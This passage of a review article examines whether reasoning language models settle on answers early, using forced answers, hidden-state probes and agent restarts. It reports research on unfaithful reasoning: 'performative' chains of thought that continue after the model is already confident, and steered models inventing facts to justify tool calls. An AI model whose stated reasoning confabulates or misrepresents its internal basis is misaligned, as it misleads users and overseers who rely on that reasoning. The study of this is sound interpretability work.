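Accuracy can seem to fall with longer reasoning even when no answer gets worse, because chains that finish drop out of the average. If three of four chains have the correct answer and two of those three then finish, accuracy among the chains still running falls from 75% to 50%. Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from real changes in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy in the chains that kept running rose by 8.5 points, but the average still fell by 8.3 points because chains on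 easier problems had finished, which lowered it by 16.8.

Another of their experiments shows how much a forced answer can differ from the one the model will give. At 90 of the points with a correct answer, they inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to admit a mistake and name a wrong answer.

| After the false correction | Correct | Gives the planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced to answer at once | 32.2% | 64.4% |
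| Allowed to continue | 93.6% | 5.0% |

Without the false correction, 94.4% of the continuations from the same points were correct. The insertion changed the answer the model would give if stopped, but hardly affected its final answer. Forcing an answer just after the insertion would therefore have recorded a change of mind that usually did not last.

This study comes closest of all the truncation studies to neuroscientists' test for commitment, since it adds contrary information partway through and tracks the choice. But keeping the right answer doesn't show that the model had committed to it. The original question is still in the input, so the model can work out the answer again and find that the supposed correction is false. A better test would change a number in the question itself at different points in the chain. A model still open to evidence should then change its answer. Zhou and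 colleagues also made no insertions before the correct answer first appeared, so their experiment can't show when the resistance began.

The words used to force an answer may also affect it. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their closing phrase pushes the model to settle on an answer when it might have kept deliberating. Zhou and colleagues tested their own phrase by cutting chains at 160 points and letting the model respond without it. At 69% of those points the model gave no answer, so the forced answer may have existed only because the phrase prompted it. At the rest, the answers with and without the phrase were either both correct or both wrong 85.7% of the time.

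### Hypothesis lock-in

If models often settle early, one explanation is *hypothesis lock-in*, which Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*. On this account, a language model picks a hypothesis in its first sentences, and each new token tends to fit that hypothesis because the earlier text already does. This makes the model more confident, but whether it is right depends only on the first pick. In drift-diffusion terms, this is an extreme case of a positive λ, where an early lead reinforces itself until later evidence has no influence.

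If lock-in were strict, longer reasoning would leave accuracy unchanged and widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. Hiremath and Hiremath tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with four instructions, from answering directly to exploring several approaches. Accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most. Average confidence rose from about 95% to 98%, so the gap halved, from 49 percentage points to about 25. Both results contradict strict lock-in. The researchers accept that real models can revise their first hypothesis, and they describe their propositions as stylised.

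The remaining evidence is weaker. Accuracy was lower with medium reasoning (65%) than with light reasoning (73%), and the model gave the same wrong answer to a syllogism, with full confidence, both with no reasoning and with a little. There were too few questions for either finding to be strong evidence. Only 574 of the 1,368 responses were valid, and the model may have been more likely to give an unusable response when it was unsure.

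The calibration figures have a more basic problem. The paper groups answers by confidence and averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. That average can't be smaller than the overall gap, yet for the longest reasoning the paper reports an average of 0.015 against an overall gap of 0.245. Either at least one of these figures is wrong, or they describe different sets of answers.

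The forced-answer studies also count against lock-in as a general account. Qwen3-4B changed its answer an average of seven times per mathematics problem, which it would not do if it had locked in at the first sentence. Lock-in may still occur on particular questions, such as ones with a tempting wrong answer. A direct test would sample many continuations after the first sentence of a chain and compare them with continuations from the question alone. If the first sentence locks in the answer, nearly all the continuations that share it should end in the same answer, even when those from the question alone differ.

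### Has anyone fitted a drift-diffusion model?

No published study seems to have fitted a drift-diffusion model to forced-answer traces. The closest is *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which uses drift-diffusion equations to describe how hidden states move from one sentence to the next in eight open models. The equations switch between several regimes, each with its own drift and noise, and 40 dimensions capture about half the variance. But these equations track the position of the hidden state, not support for one answer over another, so a good fit wouldn't show that a language model accumulates support for an answer until it reaches a bound.

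Other studies borrow different parts of the theory of human decisions. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) treats the length of a chain of thought like a person's response time and uses it to estimate a model's ability more precisely. It describes the lengths with a log-normal distribution but doesn't model the process that produces them. *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats reasoning as the discovery of clues and partly fits an equation to the average rate of discovery. An average curve could again hide sudden changes in single chains. Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model with a running belief and found activity in gpt-oss-20b that followed this belief from round to round. However, the evidence in their button task came from outside the model, as it does for an animal.

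A proper fit would start from the log odds in single chains. If they behave like an accumulator with no bound, their variance and correlations across repeated runs should follow the same formulas as for neurons, with sentences in place of seconds. A model with a bound also predicts that reasoning ends soon after the log odds reach some level.

That last prediction already looks doubtful. In the dots task, a monkey responds a fraction of a second after its decision variable reaches the bound. In gemma-4, 77 to 87% of the chain comes after the answer has settled, so the length of the chain doesn't measure how long the model took to decide. If these models have a stopping rule, it must depend on something besides the probability of the answer, such as whether the model has finished checking it. Researchers can't identify that something from forced answers, because they choose when the reasoning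 ends.

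## Reading decisions from the hidden states of reasoning models

Forcing a model to answer can affect what it says, whereas a probe reads the model's hidden states without interrupting its chain of thought.

### Three ways to predict the answer early

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared how well probes, forced answers and a reader of the text could predict the option a model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct, at many points in each chain of thought. It tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall of facts, and the harder GPQA-Diamond.

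The text reader was another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. It read the reasoning up to that point and named the option the reasoning model seemed likely to choose, or gave no prediction if the text showed no clear preference.

An ordinary linear probe, which looks at one token's hidden state, did little better than chance. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, it was right 32% of the time, when chance was about 28%. The researchers therefore used an *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and classifies the weighted combination. This probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over positions in the chain. Information about the answer seems to be stored at particular tokens, which these models can attend to later, whereas a simple accumulator's latest state contains the whole running total.

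On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference in slope between the probe's accuracy curve and the text reader's. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux questions and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond ones. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227.

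They call reasoning *performative* when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it weren't. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90% throughout. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe favoured the answer for Python 2 until step 38, when the model noticed that the question concerned Python 3, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

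The gap between the probe and the text reader exists partly because the reader was instructed not to solve the question itself and to withhold a prediction when in doubt. The gap shows that the model has not yet stated an answer in the text. The remaining text may still be useful, because the model may be using it to check its answer.

A practical test is to stop the model when the probe is confident enough and take the probe's answer. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. At thresholds that kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's original performance, it saved 68% and 50% respectively. The stopping rule uses only what the model has produced so far, so it doesn't depend on hindsight.

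Backtracking was more common when the probe was less confident. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe began at 90% confidence or higher and never fell below it. In these responses, the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that such moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe. But the overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that about one in seven of them occurred in the consistently confident responses.

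The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large probe shift as in other stretches, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed with the window length and the threshold for a large shift. Words like "wait" are therefore some evidence that the model is uncertain about the question, but they are a poor guide to when its answer changes, as they were in Scalena and colleagues' chains.

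### Recall and calculation

Whether a probe can read an answer early seems to depend on whether the model can produce that answer without reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on chains of thought from 12 tasks. In one task, Parity, the model must determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The prompt contains the whole sequence, so the model has the information it needs to work out the answer before its chain of thought begins.

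Qwen3-32B showed no sign of doing so. The probe's accuracy was 51% after the model had counted all but the last digit, where guessing gives 50%, and 94% after the last digit. On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe's accuracy instead rose sharply near the start. But this early reading was less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues interpret it as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan.

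The model can make progress while the reading stays flat, as it can when multiplying 17 by 24. One digit before the end, it may have a correct running count, but the last digit can still flip the result, so only a probe for the count itself would show the progress.

The same difference between tasks appears before any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five instruction-tuned models at the last token of the prompt. They measured the probes by *AUC*, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was about 0.99 or higher when the models had to spot anachronisms, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most.

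### Tool calls before any reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for early decisions about whether to call a tool. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B a request and a list of available tools. The models could call a tool or do something else, such as answer directly or ask for more information. Just before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations.

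The probes did worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning than before it, but were nearly perfect by the end. Their predictions from before the reasoning matched those from the end in over 80% of cases. Perhaps the model starts with a preference, reconsiders it and usually returns to it. But the dip could also come from the measurement. The last position before the reasoning always follows the same formatting, whereas the position 5% of the way in can fall on any word. Single-token probes also performed poorly in the middle of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

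To test whether the signal affects the action, Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the hidden states that preceded tool calls and subtracted the average of those that didn't. They then added a multiple of this difference, v, to the hidden state h:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes towards a tool call and a negative α pushes away from one. They report flipping the action in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the rates at the strongest setting, with 100 examples for each:

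| Model and benchmark | Call suppressed | Call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped nothing, so the effect isn't just general disruption.

After steering flipped a decision, the written reasoning often justified the new action. One user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models classified the changes in the reasoning and agreed on 58 of Qwen3-4B's induced calls on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to support the call. This is not very surprising, because there is hardly an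 honest argument for calling a tool when none fits the request. When steering suppressed a call on this benchmark, the model more typically hesitated at length.

These results don't show that the model had decided before it began to reason. The vector came from the state before the reasoning, but Esakkiraja and colleagues also applied it throughout the reasoning and the final action. With reasoning off, the strongest steering flipped only 18 to 29% of Qwen3-4B's actions, compared with 26 to 62% with reasoning on. Much of the effect may therefore build up as the model writes while being constantly steered in one direction.

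Cox and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their steering, which also covered the tokens of the final answer. In some of their cases the model stated true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. The model seems not to have based its answer on the written argument, but the steering could simply have pushed it towards one answer word at the end. When they tried the method on a reasoning model, it rarely changed the answer.

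### A decision that appears late

Mendi and Bent (2026) found almost the opposite pattern in *Why2Speak*. In their study, Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Mendi and Bent trained probes to predict the model's decision and compared them with a text-only baseline, a classifier given only the words of the prompt.

| What predicts the decision | AUC |
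|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.631 |
| Hidden state before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Hidden state 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Hidden state at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

For three quarters of the reasoning, the hidden state predicted the decision hardly better than the prompt's vocabulary did. The probe could have found an early decision, since a probe at the prompt reached 0.997 when Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the same model to answer without reasoning.

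The two studies disagree partly because only Mendi and Bent report a text-only baseline. Without one, it's unclear how much of Esakkiraja and colleagues' AUC comes from features of the prompt. Those features could be very informative, since some When2Call prompts may offer no tools at all, and part of the BFCL benchmark consists of requests that none of the tools can satisfy. Mendi and Bent's examples of moments to speak and moments to stay silent came largely from different sources, which a probe could learn to tell apart, so they also compared examples from within the same family.

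The tasks also differ. A model can often judge whether a tool fits a request without reasoning, but it seems to need reasoning to judge when to join a conversation. Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent without reasoning, and at 23.2% with reasoning, so its immediate answer usually differed from the decision it reached after reasoning. The difference between the models probably matters less, since Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B belong to the same family, but neither study ran both tasks on one model.

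Mendi and Bent's evidence for a late jump also has weaknesses. They used 196 examples and took no measurements between 75% of the way through the reasoning and the end. By the end, the model may have already written its conclusion, and the probe could simply be detecting that. On complete conversations, rather than the short excerpts in the main test, the hidden state before the reasoning did predict the decision somewhat better than the text alone.

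When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of decisions changed, compared with 40.3% when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler. The first half therefore seems to have moved decisions towards the eventual outcome, even though a probe at the halfway point could not read that outcome.

### The final answer or the next word?

A hidden state can also contain an answer because the model is about to mention it, even if the model hasn't decided on it. Suppose a model is working out which of several people fits a description and is about to write "Could it be Ben?" The hidden state just before "Ben" must contain the information needed to produce that name. If Ben turns out to be the final answer, a probe for the final answer is counted as correct at this point, although the model was only about to mention him.

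Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two signals by looking at cases where they disagree. They gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic puzzles in which only one of several candidates satisfied the rules. The model wrote out its reasoning and solved 98.7% of them. In 353 correct solutions, it named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one. Han and colleagues trained two small probes of the same kind on the hidden state at the token just before that wrong name, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

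The two targets have different chance levels. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next candidate named is always a wrong one here, so a probe that had merely learned to exclude the right answer would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. With five candidates, the two levels are 20% and 25%. The table gives the averages over the actual puzzles, along with results for a second model:

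| Model | Next name | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The probe could read the next name almost perfectly, but did not read the final answer reliably better than chance. Subtracting each chance level gives a gap between the two targets of

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

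The final answer became readable to the probe just before the model wrote it. The probe was right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 39.3% at four tokens before, and 85.7% at one token before. Two tokens after the mention, its accuracy had fallen to 38.9%. A researcher with only the final-answer probe could easily mistake this rise for the moment of decision.

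The final-answer probe might also have failed because it was too insensitive. To check, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the right candidate's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) to each hidden state, then retrained the probe. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy rose from 22.1% without the planted signal to 97.5% with it at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at a thirtieth. The probe could therefore have detected even a weak signal of this kind, but the model may represent its eventual answer in some other form, which this check doesn't test.

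In a further, exploratory experiment, they replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then wrote the other candidate's name 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement, so the name the model is about to write can change without changing the final answer. Their planned steering experiment was uninformative because it changed none of 400 answers, even at the point where the model writes the answer.

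### Where the final answer wins

Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. They tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues, again at positions where the next option letter differed from the model's final answer. Over 467 questions, the probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next letter beat that baseline by only 23.0.

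The final-answer probe beat the baseline by 40.2 points before the model had mentioned any option letter, so its accuracy didn't come only from the text. By design, the next letter to appear was also different from the model's final answer, so the words the model was about to write can't explain all of the early decodability on MMLU. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, which shows that it was detecting the model's answer rather than working out the correct one. These findings support Boppana and colleagues' main result.

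The direction of the difference matters more than its size, because the next letter is a harder target to learn than the final answer. The next letter changes during a run, while the final answer stays the same.

The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed between the puzzles and MMLU. An exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU also favoured the final answer, at least at the middle layer, so the choice of model is probably not the main cause. Han and colleagues tried to complete the comparison by using the attention probe on the puzzles, but the probe for the next name didn't train properly. They rightly did not treat this as evidence that the information was missing.

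The most likely explanation is that the model can often recall an MMLU answer at once but has to calculate the answer to a puzzle. On the puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B answered at chance without written reasoning, and a probe on Qwen3.5-4B's prompt found no trace of the final answer, so there may be no answer to find early in the chain.

### Predicting success

Some probes predict whether the model will be right rather than which answer it will give. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted with an AUC of 0.84 whether the answer would be correct. David takes this as a sign that the model assesses its chances of success almost immediately.

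Four tokens leave little room for reasoning, so the probe must be relying mostly on the question, and the question's difficulty already predicts a great deal. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. A randomly chosen correct solution therefore comes from the easy group 72.6% of the time, and a randomly chosen wrong one 18.0% of the time. A predictor that knew only the group would have an AUC of

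0.726 × 0.820 + ½(0.726 × 0.180 + 0.274 × 0.820) = 0.77

where the second term gives half credit when both solutions come from the same group. Within the groups, the probe's AUC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. Problems still vary in difficulty within a group, so even these figures needn't reflect anything about the particular attempt. David also stopped every solution at 512 tokens, and some apparent failures may just have been problems that needed longer reasoning.

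A probe trained on a model's hidden states might predict wrong answers just from how hard the problem is for the model. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare several attempts at the same problem. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared five attempts at each of 50 problems. In three of four standard models, the probe gave wrong attempts higher error scores than right ones, by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations. In the fourth, the difference was only 0.13. In a version of DeepSeek-R1, the difference was not significant and went the other way, although only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

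The probe was trained on complete solutions, so this comparison doesn't show that the signal is present early. Yuan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.79 for predictions from hidden states after the first reasoning step, against 0.59 for a classifier that read the text of that step. They interpret the gap as the model concealing what it knows. But the hidden state also reflects the question, which the text classifier didn't see, so question difficulty could again explain the gap.

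They also tried to correct errors using the signal. Removing the error direction from the hidden states raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. Blending in states from correct attempts at half strength cut one model's accuracy to zero. They conclude that the signal can be used to detect errors but does not cause them. However, an intervention that destroys the output can't show whether the signal normally has an effect.

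A forecast of success estimates what Zhou and colleagues call the verdict, not the answer available now, so even a perfect forecast would not show that the model had settled on an answer.

### Controls for a claim of early decision

A text-only baseline should receive everything the model had read by the point where the probe is applied, including the question. The baseline classifiers in these studies mostly count words, so a probe can easily outperform them. A separate language model, trained on the same text to predict the first model's decision, would be a much stricter comparison. If it does as well as the probe, the decision is predictable from the text, and the probe adds no evidence that the first model has already decided.

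A second probe, trained to predict which candidate the text will mention next, tests whether the hidden states encode upcoming words. Its chance level must be measured from real data, because models tend to discuss options in order. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on shuffled labels identified the next option 42.6% of the time, compared with a third for uniform guessing.

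Testing a probe on new material helps detect whether it has memorised its training examples. At a minimum, hidden states from one question must not appear in both the training and test sets, since states from the same chain are very similar. Applying the probe to a new task is a harder test. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on MMLU-Redux and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where they were right 68% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for gpt-oss-120b. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret. Mendi and Bent's probes, trained on short excerpts, fell to near chance on complete conversations, but new probes trained on the conversations found much the same pattern.

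The remaining control is an intervention, which *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses to label the probe's training data. The researchers copied single hidden states from a chain of thought into a run where the model answered directly, and labelled each state by whether this produced the right answer. On average it did so for 17% of states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe trained on these labels learns to identify states that the model can use to answer, not just states that correlate with the answer. But a model can still override a usable solution, as the chess network did with some moves.

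To show that a decision precedes the reasoning, a researcher could steer only the last state before the first reasoning token, then let the model continue without further steering. If the action still flips, that state helps determine it. To test for commitment, the researcher would also need to introduce new evidence after the probe has become confident, such as by adding a suitable tool to the list partway through the reasoning. None of these studies did this.

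## Commitment in language-model agents that act over many steps

Compared with a model answering a single question, a language-model agent with tools is in a situation closer to an animal's, because it receives new observations between decisions. It also makes many decisions in one run, so researchers can ask when it settles on a single action or when it settles on an approach to the whole task.

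### Comparing repeated runs

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs that an agent had settled on an approach. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions ten times each, with some randomness in its output so that the runs could diverge. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles. At each step, the agent wrote a thought, took an action such as a search, and read the result.

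Mehta and Datta ran an agent ten times on each question and recorded a hidden state from the middle of the network after the agent had written its action at step 4. They call high similarity between these states across a question's ten runs *representational commitment*. On questions where the states were more similar, the number of steps tended to vary less between runs (r = −0.35 over 94 questions). The association also appeared in two other models, and in Llama on a second benchmark.

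Part of the correlation may come from runs that were about to end. Only 65 questions had at least two usable hidden states at step 5, which means many runs must have finished at step 4. If some runs of a question answer at step 4 while others search again, their hidden states will differ because the agent has just written different actions, and their lengths will differ too. The paper doesn't report the correlation after excluding the runs that finished at step 4.

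A more serious problem is that runs that retrieve similar text will probably have similar hidden states and behave similarly. The similarity of the text retrieved in the first three steps predicted variability much better than the similarity of hidden states did (r = −0.63, or 40% of the variance against 12%). Once Mehta and Datta controlled for text similarity, the correlation between hidden-state similarity and variability fell to 0.09 in magnitude and was no longer significant. These figures imply that the two kinds of similarity correlate at about 0.64.

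This doesn't rule out internal settling, because an agent that has settled on an interpretation will tend to search for the same things in every run, which may be why the runs share text. But the hidden states add nothing measurable to what a researcher could learn by comparing the retrieved pages. Mehta and Datta suggest fixing the retrieved documents and letting only the reasoning vary, which would separate the effect of settling from the effect of shared text. The association also appeared only on easy questions (r = −0.57), not on hard ones (r = −0.02).

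Similar hidden states don't mean that the agent is right. Mean similarity was 0.903 for the 62 questions that the agent usually got right and 0.932 for the 21 that it consistently got wrong, and the difference was not significant. But the agent may have answered some of those 21 correctly. A strict text match put its accuracy at 70%, whereas a looser match in a later experiment put it at 92.3%, with only 4 of 100 questions consistently wrong. If the strict match rejected many correct answers, that alone could explain why the two groups had similar means.

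In that later experiment, Mehta and Datta added an instruction after step 3. One version told the agent to commit to a strategy and not to change it. Another was filler of the same length.

| Added after step 3 | Similarity at step 4 | Variability in length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

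The instruction to commit reduced variability by 28% compared with the filler text, but its 15% reduction compared with no added text was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The filler told the agent to take its time and work at its own pace, which might itself have made the runs more variable. It also made the hidden states more similar, while behaviour became, if anything, more variable. Adding the same text to every run can therefore make hidden states more similar without making the agent more settled. The instruction to commit did not improve accuracy.

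### Why similar runs don't date a decision

Comparing runs can't show when any one of them reached a decision. Suppose many copies of a drift-diffusion process start at x = 0, again with v = s = a = 1. Noise drives them apart, and by the time all have committed, 12% are at the opposite bound from the rest. Similarity between the copies is therefore highest at the start, before any of them has committed.

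The measure can be misleading for agents in the same way. Ten runs may look alike at step 4 because the agent has read the same page in all of them and is still undecided, or look different because it committed firmly to a different search strategy in each run at step 2. And since the correlation is across questions, its peak at step 4 shows where similarity best predicts which questions produce variable runs, not when a typical run settles. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that their design doesn't capture an agent changing its mind during a run, or refusing evidence that should have changed it.

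### Restarting a single run

A researcher can find when an agent made a decision during a run by going back to successive steps and letting the agent continue from each one several times. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* with a coding agent that fixes real software bugs. They restored the files to their exact state after a given step, gave the agent its own history up to that point, and let it continue with fresh randomness. The share of continuations that fixed the bug estimates the agent's chance of success from that step.

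Shen and colleagues applied this to 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 continuations per run. The runs all came from tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so its chance of success was reasonable at the start of each run and fell to zero by the end. In some runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of this loss, while in others the chance declined over several steps. They also located a *point of no return* in every run, after which they could be confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%.

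Reading the transcript was a poor substitute for restarting the run. Four language models read the failed runs and tried to mark the agent's first mistake, but they picked the step with the largest drop in the chance of success in only 7 of 188 answers. The chance of success did not fall at 64 of the 95 marked steps that the researchers tested.

A point of no return comes closer to measuring commitment than similarity does, because the agent receives new observations in every continuation and still fails. But it could fail because it has too few steps left, or because its edits have made the bug harder to fix, even if it would still change its diagnosis. Recording which diagnosis each continuation adopts, and not only whether it succeeds, would separate these cases. A researcher could then add a test result that contradicts the agent's current diagnosis at different steps of the run, and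 find the step from which the agent no longer responds to it.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) applied the same idea to the last step of simulated medical consultations. The researchers kept everything the agent had learned about the patient and generated its final diagnosis ten more times. With weaker models, the diagnosis was correct only about half the time in a substantial minority of runs. In those runs, the agent had finished gathering evidence without settling on a diagnosis.

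### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied single decisions within a longer task. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves through a 9-by-9 text grid, where it has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, but not its earlier moves or reasoning. The agent can deliberate about a move, but it can accumulate evidence across steps only through changes in the grid.

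The *belief-action gap* measures how much worse the agent's move is than the best move available, given what the agent seems to believe and want. Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate the probability q(s) that the agent assigns to each state s, meaning its position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. They then fitted a value g to every state, chosen so that the agent's moves would tend to lead to states of high value. The expected value of a move a is

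Q(a) = Σ q(s) × g(the state that a leads to from s)

and the gap is the highest Q among the four moves minus the Q of the move the agent made. In the paper's worked example, going up has an expected value of 3.95 and going right 2.47, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.48.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the agent move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs but doesn't make those beliefs more precise. The decoded beliefs became vaguer after reasoning. On states left out of the probe's training, the probe identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

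Less certain beliefs can shrink the gap without any change in behaviour. Suppose going up is worth 1 and going left 0 if the agent is at A, and the reverse if it is at B. An agent that believes it is at A and goes left has a gap of 1. If the agent makes the same move but the probe splits its probability evenly between A and B, both moves have an expected value of 0.5 and the gap disappears. Here the agent's position is printed in the prompt, so much of the uncertainty may come from the probe rather than the agent.

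The paper also reports how much the agent would gain from knowing the state for certain. Adding this gain to the gap gives the total expected loss. On the states left out of the probe's training, the total fell only from 0.700 to 0.670. The values are uncertain too, since the model fitted to moves made without reasoning predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four. Reasoning probably improves the agent's consistency, but by less than the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 suggests.

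### When the preferred move settles

Okcu and colleagues followed 1,276 decisions as they formed by forcing the agent to choose a move at about 77 points in each chain of thought. They define commitment as the first point after which the preferred move never changes. They gave the agent no new evidence at that point, so this definition captures stabilisation. The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six switches.

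In 753 decisions, the text also had an identifiable sentence where it settled on the final move. The forced move had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Some of this lead comes from the strict definition of when the text settles, which requires a concluding sentence that names the move and no later sentence that mentions a different one. The forced move settled before the agent had mentioned any move as an option in only 37% of decisions.

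The figures of 49% and six switches are less informative than they look. Take a running total that adds up pure noise, with no drift and no bound, and let its sign at the end decide between two options. The probability that its last change of sign comes within the first fraction f of the time is

(2/π) arcsin(√f)

which equals one half at f = 0.5. The median settling point is therefore exactly halfway. Someone who checked such a total 77 times would see about five changes of sign. So a process with no moment of decision at all, which simply runs until someone asks for an answer, would give nearly the same figures.

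The agent's preferred move was optimal at 76.7% of the checkpoints, so its choices are not just noise. Its settling point also depended on the length of the reasoning, with a median of 32% in the shortest quarter of traces and 60% in the longest, whereas the noise process has a median of 50% at any length. Comparing the full distributions would be a sharper test, because half of the noise totals settle in the first 15% or the last 15% of the time and relatively few settle in the middle.

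Okcu and colleagues repeatedly asked the agent about the key, the door and the four neighbouring cells. The correctness of at least one answer changed in only 14 of the 682 cases where the agent changed its preferred move. The agent may have been revising its route rather than its view of its surroundings, but these questions don't cover the route. The agent also seems to have kept working on the problem after the settling point, since problem-solving sentences rose from 25% of the text before it to 45% afterwards.

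### Changing the reasoning or the hidden states

Okcu and colleagues tested whether the prompt or the reasoning controls the agent's move. They gave the agent the prompt from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another, in which it had chosen a different move. They cut the reasoning off after 10%, 50% or 90% of its length and forced the agent to choose a move. Across 396 such pairs, the agent gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the cut, to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the decision that supplied the prompt.

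This result does not establish commitment. The agent sticks to the old reasoning after the grid has changed, but its early reasoning mostly describes the grid, so the transplanted text includes much of the old evidence. As in the chess network, a fair test has to change the evidence everywhere it is stored. The result for the earliest cut is also puzzling because, in ordinary runs, the eventual move has an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning. The pairs chosen for this experiment may therefore be unusual.

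Adding a single sentence could also change the forced move. The researchers inserted a remark in which the agent seemed to recheck the grid and conclude that its second choice was correct. The forced move switched every time when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when the probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases. But the agent had to answer immediately after the added sentence. When Zhou and colleagues inserted false corrections into mathematical reasoning, most of the resulting changes disappeared once the model could continue.

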